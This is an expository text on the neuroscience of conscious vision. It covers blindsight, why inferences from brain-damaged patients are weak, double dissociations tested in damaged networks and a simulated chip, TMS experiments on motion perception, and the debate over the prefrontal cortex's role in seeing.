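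The remaining disagreement is about a signal that guides a patient's choices but that the patient never reports, even when questioned carefully. Phillips would say that the patient felt something too faint or strange to acknowledge. Michel and Lau distinguish the response criterion, which determines what a person says, from a possible perceptual criterion, which a signal must pass before the person experiences anything. They point out that nerve cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, and people don't then see faint elephants. A strict response criterion and a strict perceptual criterion can produce exactly the same answers.

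Researchers can sometimes tell a response criterion from a perceptual criterion indirectly. If rewards or instructions easily change a patient's reports, the response criterion is probably responsible. If nothing changes them, the perceptual criterion becomes more plausible, but a response criterion that is very hard to shift would produce the same result. Confidence ratings have the same limitation, both here and in the dispute over prefrontal damage. *Deflating inflation* objects that researchers who model blindsight with criteria and confidence ratings assume, without argument, that these reveal what a patient's vision is like. Phillips also relies on an assumption, that a signal a person can use for deliberate choices is conscious. A patient's answers can't test either assumption, because researchers must accept one of them before they can interpret the answers.

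## Why deductions from patients are hard to build on

Experimental scientists usually make progress by drawing a conclusion from one experiment, deducing what should happen in another, running it, and starting again from the result. A series of experiments can settle questions that a single one rarely can, because each new result also tests the conclusions that led to it. For example, a geneticist who suspects that a certain gene helps flies see can remove the gene, put it back, and then remove it only from the cells of the eye.

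Researchers who study accidental brain injuries can deduce a prediction from their findings, but they usually have to wait for a suitable injury to test it. Suppose studies of blindsight lead a researcher to think people see only when signals return to the primary visual cortex, V1, from higher visual areas. The ideal test would be a patient who has lost the returning fibres and nothing else. No stroke does such precise damage, and no ethics committee would let a surgeon do it on purpose. The researcher also can't restore a blindsight patient's V1 to find out whether his sight comes back, or destroy it a second time to find out whether he goes blind again.

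Researchers who want to repeat an experiment on a second patient can usually find only someone with damage in roughly the same place. G.Y. lost most of his left V1 in a childhood accident. *A clinico-anatomical dissection of the magnocellular and parvocellular pathways* (2024) describes YL, a man in his late twenties who became blind on his right side after an operation on a brain tumour three years earlier. He has Riddoch syndrome, so he can still perceive movement in his blind field. Both men are blind on the same side, but their injuries differ in cause, extent and age. If an experiment worked with G.Y. and failed with YL, any of these differences could be responsible. Researchers would need more patients to find out which, and those patients would differ in other ways.

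### How doubt accumulates

Without tests along the way, an argument from a patient to a theory becomes less certain with every step. An argument from G.Y. to the view that seeing depends on signals returning to V1 might have five steps:

1. The accident destroyed V1 in G.Y.'s left hemisphere.
2. He has no visual experience on his right, and is not merely reluctant to report it.
3. He lacks the experience because of the damage to V1, and not because of damage elsewhere.
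4. Healthy people depend on V1 in the same way.
5. V1 matters because signals return to it from higher areas, and not just because it passes signals on to them.

If each step is 80% likely to be right, given that the earlier ones are, the probability that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who finds every step plausible should therefore expect the argument to fail somewhere. Its conclusion may be true anyway, but the argument would not be a good reason to believe it. Even if each step were 90% likely to be right, the probability that all five are right would be only 59%.

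An experimenter can stop and test each step. If a correct step passes the test 90% of the time and a mistaken step passes 15% of the time, passing multiplies the odds that the step is right by 6 (0.90/0.15). Odds of 4 to 1 (80%) become 24 to 1 (96%). If all five steps pass such a test, the probability that the whole argument is sound rises from 33% to 82%.

The same problem makes theories hard to refute. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction. When the prediction fails, they can blame one of those assumptions instead. For example, S.L. reported glimpses in her blind field although her left V1 was gone. Someone who believes that vision requires V1 can reply that her glimpses were not visual, that a few working cells survived, or that her brain had reorganised.

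Such replies are often reasonable. Suppose that a theory has a 50% chance of being true, and that deriving a prediction about a patient from it requires four independent assumptions, each 80% likely to be true. If the theory and all four assumptions are true, the prediction will succeed. Otherwise, it has a 50% chance of failing. If it fails, the probability that the theory is true drops only to 37%, because a faulty assumption could easily be to blame. If researchers had checked the assumptions beforehand and become 98% sure of each, the same failure would lower the theory's probability to 7%.

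### Single and double dissociations

Since researchers cannot choose the next lesion, they try to learn more from existing patients by comparing what each can and cannot do. In a single dissociation, a patient fails one task and passes another. This suggests that the tasks depend on different parts of the mind, but the failed task may just be harder. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, quotes Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. It would be odd to conclude that the brain has separate systems for the two, since rare words are harder to read.

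A patient who passes task 1 and fails task 2 may fail only because task 2 is harder. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a remedy he called double dissociation, in which researchers also look for a patient who passes task 2 and fails task 1. Such a patient would show that task 2 is not harder for everyone.

Henry Molaison and K.F. form a famous double dissociation between short-term and long-term memory. After his operation, Molaison could not store new events in long-term memory, but he could repeat six digits in order. K.F., who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits he heard, yet he learned new material at a normal rate. Most psychologists in the 1960s thought that information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory, so K.F. should have had trouble learning. When Elizabeth Warrington, who had tested K.F., first told Shallice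 about him, Shallice replied that such a case was theoretically impossible.

Blindsight is a single dissociation, since patients fail to report objects but guess correctly about them. A sceptic can say that reporting is the harder task because it requires a stronger signal. A double dissociation would also require a patient who reports objects reliably but cannot say anything correct about them. Some of the patients whom Clémentine Garric and colleagues described as having "blindsense" seem to fit, which is one reason the finding is worth confirming.

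Shallice showed that even two opposite patterns of impairment may have a single cause. The invented scores below come from two tasks that depend on the same system. Performance on task 1 holds up well under moderate damage and then drops sharply, while performance on task 2 declines steadily.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 100% | 100% |
| Patient A, moderate damage | 95% | 70% |
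| Patient B, severe damage | 20% | 40% |

Different amounts of damage to a single system can produce what looks like a double dissociation, which Shallice calls a resource artefact. For example, patient A may do better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B the reverse, only because B has lost more of the system. This is easy to detect by comparing the patients, because A does better than B on both tasks. A stricter criterion requires A to do better than B on task 1 and B to do better than A on task 2. Different amounts of damage to one system cannot produce that pattern, as long as more damage never improves performance.

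Even a pattern that meets this criterion proves less than it seems to. Stone and Davies (1993), in *Cognitive Neuropsychology and the Philosophy of Mind*, discuss two people with reading problems. W.B. read 85% of familiar words correctly, including ones with irregular spellings, but none of 20 invented words such as "vib". M.P. could read invented words but pronounced "pint" to rhyme with "hint". Many psychologists inferred that the mind has two separate routes for reading aloud, one that looks up whole words and one that converts letters into sounds. Stone and Davies point out that, even if the mind consists of distinct components, it strictly follows only that each kind of reading uses at least one component that the other does not, so the two routes might share all their other components.

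Two patients can show a double dissociation even when there are no separate components. Shallice imagines one patient who can see at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and another who can see at 15 but not at 9. The double dissociation is perfect, but the patients have lost different patches of one continuous map of the visual field.

### Damaging a network

Nobody knows the true organisation of the brain, so researchers cannot easily check how often these inferences go wrong. They can, however, test the same kind of inference on artificial systems whose workings they know. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut did this with a neural network, a computer program made of simple connected units that learns from examples. He based it on networks he had built with Shallice.

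*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes the experiment, in which Plaut trained a network to read 40 words. The network had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds. A layer of 10 more units connected the letters to the meanings, and another 10 "clean-up" units helped the network settle on the exact meaning when its first attempt was only close. Concrete words, such as the names of objects, had many features of meaning, while abstract words had few.

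When Plaut removed connections between the letters and the next layer, the network lost mainly abstract words. When he removed connections to the clean-up units, it lost mainly concrete words. Two real patients show a similar pattern. C.A.V. could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while P.W. could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. They meet Shallice's stricter criterion, since each reads one kind of word better than the other does. This doesn't show that the brain has separate modules for abstract and concrete words, meaning components that each do their own job fairly independently of the rest, because Plaut's network had no such modules. Every word used both sets of connections, and concrete words relied more on the clean-up units because concrete words had more features to get right.

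Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is largely about the word "module", because the two places Plaut damaged did contribute differently to reading. He also warns that results from small networks can be misleading. Some early models relied so heavily on a few units that removing them had erratic effects, including apparent double dissociations. These disappeared when he and Nick Chater used larger networks that relied on many units. Damage throughout these larger networks produced only single dissociations when other factors, such as how often each word appeared in training, were equal. Bullinaria found that avoiding the erratic effects could take tens or hundreds of times as many units as a network needs to learn its task.

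Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, used a simpler network, with one set of units for the sounds of words and one for their meanings. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the connections. At every level of damage to the connections between sounds and meanings, some copies became worse at abstract words and others at concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units impaired performance only on concrete words.

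Their result is more worrying for case studies than Plaut's main finding, because the opposite deficits came from similar amounts of damage to the same pathway. Two patients could therefore differ because they happened to lose different connections. If researchers published the two most extreme patients out of a hundred, the pair would look like strong evidence for two modules. However, the network was small, so Bullinaria's objection may apply.

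### Removing transistors

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the chip that ran early Atari games. Engineers understand this chip completely, and a simulation reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

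Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 was necessary for some games but not others. These transistors perform parts of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that some games need and others don't. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some of them were specifically for *Donkey Kong*.

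Jonas and Kording think their result would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, because a game uses many at once. The tasks that researchers give to patients also combine many operations. Someone who reports the colour of a light has to see it, remember it, decide what to call it and speak. Damage in patients is also harder to interpret than the chip experiment, which removed one component at a time, because a stroke destroys many components at once and the brain can reorganise afterwards.

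The comparison has limits. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the parts of a mammal's brain are much more specialised than the chip's, and that removing a larger piece, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate one function from another. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a 2014 parable, a neuropsychologist does something similar. She tests a hundred computers whose insides have been hit with a hammer, selects the few that cannot display video properly, and finds that they all have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the display, but she still does not know how a computer produces a picture. Patients can likewise provide good evidence that a region is necessary for an experience without showing which process in that region matters, and most theories of consciousness are about the process.

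### The defence of dissociations

Davies argues that these demonstrations refute a claim that hardly anyone made. He says that researchers who move from a double dissociation to separate modules are inferring the best explanation of the evidence, as other scientists do. One counterexample would be enough to discredit that inference if they treated it as a logical deduction. He notes that critics have written papers with titles like "Why double dissociations don't mean much", but nobody has written "Reaction times don't mean much", although reaction times do not logically entail any theory either.

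Shallice, who did more than most to establish the method, complained in 1988 that colleagues were treating explanations in terms of separate systems "illicitly as almost having the force of a logical inference". On Davies's account, a double dissociation should shift support between theories that researchers have already stated. K.F.'s case did this in the dispute over memory. It was very hard to explain if all information had to pass through short-term memory, though it did not reveal how memory works.

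This defence is convincing, and it applies to single dissociations too. Nick Chater accepts that double dissociations cannot in general reveal modules, but argues that even a single dissociation can be a powerful constraint if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. For instance, some network models of reading have trouble reproducing the reading pattern of a patient like W.B. Dissociations are therefore best used to rule out explanations, but ruling one out usually leaves several others, and choosing between them requires a further test.

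### Interventions that researchers can switch off

A reversible intervention is a temporary disturbance of brain function that researchers can switch off and repeat. They can test the same brain with and without the disturbance, and use each result to decide what to disturb next.

Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency*, uses a radio to explain why control of this kind is valuable. Cutting the mains stops the music, but it also stops the fridge, so we learn little about radios from it. The on/off switch affects only the radio, but it has just two settings. The volume knob has many settings, and someone who has tried a few can predict how the rest will change the sound. Mckilliam thinks researchers should look for the brain's equivalents of the knob. A stroke offers no such control, and is more like cutting a cable somewhere in the house.

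Havlík, Hlinka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards causal mechanisms of consciousness through focused transcranial brain stimulation*, also want researchers to intervene in the brain instead of only recording from it. They see promise in newer ways of focusing electric currents through the scalp.

The most common method in research on vision is transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that induces an electric current in the cortex underneath. *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the brain*, a 2022 consensus paper, reports that a pulse over the early visual areas can stop people from recognising three briefly flashed letters, and that the effect is strongest 70 to 100 milliseconds after the letters appear. Researchers can vary the timing of the pulse as a control, which they can't do with a lesion. A pulse at the wrong moment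 makes the same click and tap on the scalp, so if only a pulse at the right moment disrupts vision, the click and tap are not responsible.

Electrodes inside the skull can reach places that a coil cannot. Surgeons use them to map the brain during operations, and doctors implant them for longer to find the source of a patient's seizures. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 articles, most of them about recordings from such electrodes, which can pick up the activity of a few millimetres of cortex. The same electrodes can also deliver current, so researchers can find a site that becomes active during an experience and then disturb it.

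Doctors can also temporarily disable most of one hemisphere. In the Wada test, which some patients have before epilepsy surgery, a doctor injects a short-acting anaesthetic into an artery that supplies one side of the brain. The doctor then has several minutes to examine what the other hemisphere does alone, and can later repeat the test on the other side. Most patients stay awake, which is good evidence that consciousness as a whole does not depend on either hemisphere in particular. But the drug spreads along the artery's branches, as stroke damage does, so it often misses the back of the hemisphere. Patients who temporarily cannot speak are also hard to question.

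Some of the most striking experiments on consciousness as a whole are on animals. When researchers stimulated the central thalamus of anaesthetised macaques through implanted electrodes, the monkeys opened their eyes and moved as if they were waking up, then became unresponsive again soon after the current stopped. Stimulating a nearby part of the thalamus had much less effect. Researchers can repeat this many times in one animal while varying the place, strength and frequency of the current, which makes it much better causal evidence than a coma after a stroke. However, a monkey cannot say whether it is having experiences, and opening its eyes may show only that it is awake.

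### A chain of experiments on seeing motion

Some patients lose the ability to see movement after a brain injury, a condition called akinetopsia. Such cases drew attention to V5, a small area towards the back of the brain that responds to moving objects. Because the injuries were often large, researchers could not be sure that damage to V5 alone had caused the loss.

Beckers and Hömberg (1992), in *Cerebral visual motion blindness*, tested whether V5 is necessary for seeing motion normally by applying magnetic pulses over a region about a centimetre across at the position of V5. The pulses briefly abolished the perception of motion and left other vision intact. Pulses over V1 had a weaker effect. The results supported the conclusion that V5 is necessary, and the method removed most of the doubts that come with an injury, such as damage to neighbouring areas, reorganisation and a missing baseline.

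It did not show whether activity in V5 is enough for awareness of motion. V5 gets most of its input from V1 and sends strong signals back. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory implies that people become aware of motion only when this exchange takes place. TMS gave researchers a way to activate V5 directly. A pulse over V5 can make people see a moving flash of light, called a phosphene, when nothing is there. According to *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision* (2014), phosphenes suggest that many of the steps that normally come before the cortex, including subcortical ones, are not necessary for a visual experience.

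Alan Cowey and Vincent Walsh then asked whether people without V1 see phosphenes. In 2000 they reported that a person whose eyes no longer worked saw normal phosphenes, though only near the centre of the visual field, so blindness does not by itself prevent phosphenes. They also tested G.Y., as Silvanto and Campana describe in *Awareness in primary visual cortex*. He saw phosphenes when Cowey and Walsh stimulated his undamaged hemisphere, but not when they stimulated the surviving visual areas on the damaged side. This is what one would expect if phosphenes required V5 to send signals back to V1 on the same side. But G.Y. had lived without that part of V1 since he was eight, and his V5 might have changed.

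The next experiment used healthy people. Pascual-Leone and Walsh (2001), in *Fast backprojections from the motion to the primary visual area*, reasoned that a pulse over V1 should interfere with a phosphene from V5 if it arrives at the same time as the signals returning from V5. According to *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness*, a review of such studies, people were less likely to see the phosphene move when the pulse over V1 came between 5 and 45 milliseconds after the pulse over V5, and the effect was greatest at 25 milliseconds. A pulse over V1 did not interfere when it came before the pulse over V5.

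This result bears on the fourth and fifth steps of the argument from G.Y., which evidence from patients can do little to support. It suggests that healthy people also need V1, at a moment when signals could be coming back from V5. *Behavior in Oblivion*, a review of unconscious processing, describes the experiment as the first empirical support for the claim that recurrent processing is necessary for conscious vision. However, the researchers inferred the returning signals from the timing and did not observe them directly.

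A later experiment seemed to conflict with this one. Some people see phosphenes when researchers stimulate the parietal lobe. *Characterization of Visual Percepts Evoked by Noninvasive Stimulation* reports that people still saw these after the researchers had temporarily suppressed activity at a site at the back of the head where stimulation also produced phosphenes. If the site was V1, V1 is not necessary for every visual experience. The researchers concluded that the site was not V1. Most of V1 lies in a deep fold on the inner surface of the brain, and their coil was at least two centimetres from the midline, so it probably affected the neighbouring areas V2 and V3. They kept the theory and rejected an assumption, as Duhem would have predicted. But others can test this assumption by using scans to aim the coil or by choosing people whose V1 lies closer to the skull.

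The explanation also raises a question about the 2001 experiment, since its pulses over "V1" may have disturbed V2 and V3 as well. If they did, the experiment still supports the idea that early visual areas must receive signals back, but not that V1 in particular must.

Cowey and Walsh, with other colleagues, later tested G.Y. again to find out whether V5 needs V1 on the same side. If it does, he should never see a phosphene in his blind field. He saw one when they stimulated V5 in both hemispheres together, but again saw nothing when they stimulated it only on the damaged side. In another experiment, Juha Silvanto, Cowey and Walsh stimulated visual areas in both hemispheres, and G.Y. saw red in his blind field for the first time (OphthalmologyWeb's *Seeing Color In 'Blindsight'*). They suggested that the intact hemisphere may make this possible.

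These experiments refute the claim that nobody can have a visual experience in part of the visual field without the matching part of V1. G.Y. still has V1 in his right hemisphere, so the experiments leave open whether some part of V1 must be working. Stimulating V5 on both sides in someone with no V1 at all would test this, but such patients are extremely rare.

### Fast and slow movement

The phosphene experiments did not test ordinary seeing, in which signals come from the eyes. *Area V5*, a 2015 review, argues that V5 can support a crude experience of motion without V1, and so without signals back from it. G.Y. could tell which way fast, high-contrast objects were moving in his blind field and said that he was aware of them. Scans showed matching activity in V5. He could not judge slow movement or consciously detect it.

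Speed might matter because signals about motion can reach V5 by two routes, a fast, direct one from below the cortex and a slower one through V1. *Decoupling of early V5 motion processing from visual awareness* (2020) tested this idea in healthy people, using patterns that moved at 4.4 or 23 degrees of visual angle per second. The researchers applied pulses to V5 or V1 at six delays, from about 27 to 160 milliseconds after the pattern appeared. They measured how well people judged the direction of movement separately from whether they were aware of it.

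Pulses over V5 disrupted judgements of fast movement at about 53 milliseconds, earlier than for slow movement. This supports the idea that fast movement has a quicker route to V5. The researchers concluded that V5's early processing of motion is separate from awareness of it. If so, that route could explain how G.Y. judges fast movement correctly, but not why he is aware of it. His V5 may work differently from other people's after decades with hardly any input from V1, or his awareness may depend on his intact hemisphere.

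V5 consists of at least two parts, and researchers now also ask what each one does. Strong, Silson and colleagues (2016), in *A Direct Demonstration of Functional Differences between Subdivisions of Human V5/MT+*, located both parts in each volunteer with fMRI and disrupted them separately. Disrupting either one made it harder to judge dots that drifted in one direction, but the effects differed when the dots moved in other patterns, such as expanding or rotating. A stroke would be unlikely to destroy one of these neighbouring parts and spare the other.

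After three decades, researchers still disagree about whether V1 is necessary for seeing motion. But they have replaced one vague question with several narrower ones, and each step began with a prediction from the previous one. G.Y. contributed repeatedly because he could return for new tests. These taught researchers more than his lesion alone could have, because they could switch his remaining visual areas on and off.

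### What stimulation cannot do

Magnetic pulses weaken quickly with distance, so a coil mainly affects the cortex near the skull. It misses much of V1 and cannot directly reach the thalamus or the brainstem, which matter most to theorists who locate consciousness below the cortex.

A pulse of transcranial magnetic stimulation makes nerve cells send signals to the areas they connect with, so a researcher who stimulates V5 also disturbs those areas. This resembles diaschisis, in which a lesion impairs distant tissue. Researchers can sometimes use this spread, as Pascual-Leone and Walsh did with the signals that V5 sends to V1, but it makes claims about a single area harder to defend.

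The effects of stimulation are also brief and partial, which makes the method safe and rules out long-term reorganisation as an explanation. But a disturbance that lasts a fraction of a second may be too weak to abolish an experience that depends on a large network. If stimulating one site in the prefrontal cortex leaves vision unchanged, for example, the rest of the network may have kept working without it. A brief pulse also can't show what a person could learn to do without the area.

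Reports are also hard to interpret in stimulation studies. Several teams have claimed to produce blindsight in healthy people by applying TMS to the back of the head. In one study, volunteers could move their eyes to objects they said they had not seen. *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* (2013) re-examined such claims using d′, a measure of sensitivity that does not depend on how readily a person reports seeing something. It found that the vision volunteers reported as unconscious was in fact conscious. The same apparent unconscious vision occurred under control conditions, in which the pulses did not disrupt the visual cortex. The earlier studies had rarely reported such controls, so volunteers' caution about reporting what they saw could explain the results.

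Samples are also small. *Akinetopsia*, a systematic review from February 2025, found only six publications on motion blindness caused by stimulation, with 27 participants between them. Two were women whose V5 was electrically stimulated during brain surgery. Stimulation in one woman's left hemisphere disturbed her perception of motion on both sides of the visual field. Stimulation in the other's right hemisphere impaired her judgements of rightward movement much more (63%) than leftward (19%) or upward (5%). With one patient for each hemisphere, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the hemisphere, the exact position of the electrode or the person.

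Electrodes inside the skull avoid the problems of depth and precision but bring back some of the problems of case studies. Stockart and colleagues point out that the patients have epilepsy, which can change how the brain is organised, and that doctors place the electrodes where they suspect the seizures begin. Every patient therefore has electrodes in different places, and some areas have none. Researchers can reduce the problem of epilepsy by showing the same effect in several patients whose seizures start in different places. Uneven coverage is harder to avoid, and it particularly affects the occipital and parietal lobes, where several theories expect to find the basis of visual experience.

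## A worked dispute: prefrontal damage and conscious perception

Theorists of consciousness disagree about the prefrontal cortex's role in conscious perception. Higher-order and global workspace theorists usually consider it central, while supporters of recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory think the back of the cortex is enough. Michel's *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex* calls the two camps prefrontalists and localists.

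If nobody can see consciously without a working prefrontal cortex, one well-documented patient could refute the prefrontalists. Localists think they have found several.

### Patients who went on seeing

The best-known case is Patient A, the subject of a 1936 book by the neurologist Richard Brickner. Surgeons had removed much of both frontal lobes. Afterwards he was childlike and boasted even more than before, but tests found no problem with his vision, and in the book's many quotations he never says that the world looks different. Boly and colleagues repeat a story that he once toured a neurological institute with a group that included two distinguished neurologists, and that for more than an hour nobody noticed anything unusual about him.

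Boly's team cite other patients. Wilder Penfield removed tissue from both frontal lobes of a man known as K.M. to treat his epilepsy, and K.M.'s IQ then rose. Another young man fell on an iron spike that went through both frontal lobes. He later married, raised two children and had a career, and never complained of trouble with perception.

Kozuch (2013), in *Prefrontal lesion evidence against higher-order theories of consciousness*, describes a 1949 study in which Heath and colleagues tested the vision of 23 psychiatric patients before and after operations that removed various parts of the prefrontal cortex on both sides. They measured sharpness of vision with letter charts, and looked for blind spots by showing small white objects against a black screen in a candlelit room. No patient's eyesight became less sharp, none developed a blind spot or a problem with colours, and none reported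 a change in their visual experience. Three of the patients had lost the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part, which many higher-order theorists consider the most likely source of higher-order representations.

Kozuch (2023) reports in *A Legion of Lesions* that Feuchtwanger reviewed 200 people with prefrontal damage in 1923 and found perceptual deficits in only two. The survey included unremarkable patients as well as striking ones.

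### How much tissue was missing

Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau replied to Boly's team in a companion paper. In photographs of Patient A's brain that Brickner published in 1952, they saw that large parts of the right prefrontal cortex remained. Boly's team print photographs from the same publication but describe the removal as complete except for Broca's area and a strip next to the motor cortex. Kozuch, who also argues against prefrontal theories, now says only that Patient A lost all or most of the region.

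The two sides also disagree about how much of his prefrontal cortex K.M. lost. Boly's team call his operation a near-complete removal of the prefrontal cortex, but Donald Hebb and Penfield estimated in the original report that it took out about a third of the frontal lobes. K.M. lost more than a third of his prefrontal cortex, because Penfield spared the motor areas, which are part of the frontal lobes but not of the prefrontal cortex. Hebb and Penfield also warned that their estimate might be too low. Even so, their diagram shows that much of the ridge along the top of the frontal lobes survived.

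Nobody has yet documented a person who sees without any prefrontal cortex, so the lesion argument does not refute the strict claim that some prefrontal cortex is necessary. Patient A's remaining prefrontal tissue might have mattered as much as BT's last centimetre of corpus callosum. The patients do show that people can lose a great deal of prefrontal cortex and still see well enough to pass ordinary tests.

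Between them, the patients have lost tissue in every major division of the prefrontal cortex without any obvious effect on what they see. Kozuch thinks this is enough to undermine higher-order theories. He argues that if a network produces higher-order representations, destroying one part of it should disturb the whole, just as damage to any of several places in the attention network impairs attention.

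A defender can reply that the divisions can stand in for one another, so no single one is necessary. Kozuch finds this implausible because, on a higher-order theory, the brain already has to represent a second time everything a person consciously sees, and evolution is unlikely to have devoted more resources to a spare system that does the same. This is a reasonable objection to theories that require so many extra representations, but a weaker one to workspace theory, since Dehaene describes the workspace as a redundant network.

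### Patients too impaired for testing

Knight, a neurologist, has examined patients with nearly complete damage to the outer surface of the prefrontal cortex on both sides. According to the companion paper, they often seem almost completely disconnected from the external world and unaware of it. Journals rarely describe them in detail because they cannot take part in formal tests. Michel calls this survivorship bias. He thinks an injury that destroyed the whole prefrontal cortex would probably kill most people, and that the survivors researchers can test have smaller lesions, often from long ago.

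Case reports usually overrepresent the most dramatic patients, but here those patients go unreported. This selection effect weakens the lesion argument, because the published patients are the ones most likely to seem conscious.

However, it doesn't show that the missing patients are unconscious. Damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, can cause akinetic mutism, in which people lie awake and follow others with their eyes but neither speak nor act. Some who recovered said they had been aware of their surroundings but had no urge to do anything. One woman said she had followed conversations but had "nothing to say". Knight's patients may be in a similar state. Kozuch argues that people who cannot report anything are evidence for neither side.

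The people who recovered are a selected group too. They may have had milder damage than those who never spoke again, and some recovered patients remember nothing of the time they were mute. Their reports show that a person can be conscious while mute, but not that all mute patients are conscious.

Localists have some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's report. About half of people in a vegetative state soon after a head injury have frontal lesions, but these lesions do not predict who will recover.

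### Recovery from the damage

Researchers have usually tested these patients months or years after their injuries, and Odegaard's team suggest that by then undamaged parts of the frontal and parietal lobes may have taken over. They cite a 2010 study by Bradley Voytek and colleagues of people with prefrontal damage on one side. On trials that these patients got right, the intact side was more active. Kozuch objects that the study included no healthy people, so it cannot show that the patients had recovered to a normal level.

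He takes an experiment on two monkeys more seriously. In 2018 Ainsworth and colleagues made prefrontal lesions on one side of each monkey's brain. The monkeys became worse at detecting objects and at holding information in mind, but recovered within three months. The researchers then damaged the other side. The new deficits were more severe and still present six months later.

These results suggest that the intact side can compensate for one-sided damage but that recovery is much poorer after damage to both sides. They give prefrontalists a good reason to discount patients with one-sided lesions, but not Heath's patients, who had surgery on both sides.

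Kozuch also points out that people with prefrontal damage often have lasting trouble with memory, planning and noticing targets, in some studies up to 25 years after the injury. If the prefrontal cortex also makes vision conscious, the brain must repair that function nearly every time while often failing to repair the others. This is hard to believe unless conscious vision needs much less prefrontal tissue than planning does, which nobody has shown.

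*A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* describes a monkey experiment by Nakamura and Mishkin that prefrontalists also cite. The researchers damaged the frontal and parietal lobes on one side and, in the other hemisphere, made lesions that stopped visual signals from reaching those lobes. The monkeys then behaved as if permanently blind, so an intact visual cortex was not enough for visual behaviour. But the lesions also involved the parietal lobes, and a localist can say that the monkeys still saw but could no longer act on what they saw.

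### Small deficits in controlled tests

People with prefrontal damage do worse than healthy people on some difficult visual tests. In *Causal role of prefrontal cortex in the threshold for access to consciousness* (2009), Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues used visual masking, in which a second image hides the first if it follows quickly enough. They flashed a letter for 16 milliseconds and then four other letters around it. On average, patients with prefrontal lesions needed an interval about 20 milliseconds longer than healthy people did to report seeing the first letter.

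The difference remained when the team controlled for attention, and it was largest after damage to the front of the left prefrontal cortex. The damage affected whether patients said they saw the letter more than how accurately they identified it. When they reported seeing it, their accuracy was essentially normal. Boly's team reply that the patients saw the letters once they had slightly more time, so the damaged areas may adjust the threshold for seeing without producing the experience.

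Other studies also found modest effects. *Conscious perception in patients with prefrontal damage* (Colás, Chica and colleagues, 2019) compared people with damage to the right prefrontal cortex with matched healthy people. The contrast patients needed to see very faint patterns was related to damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the superior longitudinal fasciculus, the set of fibres that includes the tract involved in line bisection. Barceló and colleagues (2000) found that people with one-sided prefrontal damage missed more targets on the opposite side and had weaker electrical responses in their visual areas.

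Neglect looks like a larger effect, and it occasionally follows damage to the frontal eye fields, which help direct the eyes and attention. Michel counts such cases as evidence for prefrontalism because the visual cortex can still process an object the person fails to notice. Kozuch thinks neglect is only a disorder of attention. He argues that if the frontal eye fields made vision conscious, damage to both sides should remove awareness of the whole visual field, but it does not.

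### Confidence after prefrontal damage

The study that prefrontalists cite most for the size of its effect tested metacognition, the ability to judge one's own mental performance, rather than conscious perception. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) compared seven people whose lesions included the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain, to 11 people with temporal lobe lesions and 19 healthy people. All the patients had had surgery for epilepsy or a tumour at least six months earlier.

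In the perception task, two circles full of dots appeared for 0.7 seconds. One always contained 50 dots, and people had to say which contained more. The difference shrank by one dot after two correct answers in a row and grew by one dot after a mistake, which kept everyone at about the same accuracy. After each answer, people rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They also rated their confidence in each answer in a memory task, where they had to say which of two words had been on a list they had studied.

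The researchers then calculated how well confidence separated correct answers from mistakes. They expressed this as a d′ value, the measure of sensitivity, and divided it by the person's d′ on the task itself. A ratio of 1 means the person's confidence reflects all the information behind their answers.

| | Anterior prefrontal damage (7) | Temporal lobe damage (11) | Healthy (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
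| Correct answers, dots | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Average confidence, dots | 3.91 | 3.83 | 4.15 |
| Ratio for dots | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Ratio for memory | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The patients with prefrontal damage compared the dots as accurately as anyone else and were about as confident on average. But their confidence was a much poorer guide to when they were right, and the ratio that measures this was roughly half that of healthy people. Their ratio for memory was normal, so they had not misunderstood the rating scale or used it carelessly.

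With only seven patients, the result needs repeating. The difference between the two patient groups was borderline significant (p = 0.059 on one test and 0.044 on another). The prefrontal lesions also spread beyond the anterior part and into the white matter. The result is a single dissociation, so judging one's own perception may be harder than judging one's own memory, though Fleming and colleagues consider this unlikely because the tasks were well matched.

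### Temporary disruption

In a 2010 experiment, Rounis and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to dampen activity in volunteers' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an effect that can last up to 20 minutes. Two shapes appeared side by side, followed by a mask, and the volunteers reported which shape was on which side and how clearly they had seen them compared with other trials. After the stimulation, they identified the arrangement as well as before but rated the shapes as less clear, and their ratings predicted their accuracy less well. Because the brain had no time to reorganise, the result usefully complements the lesion studies.

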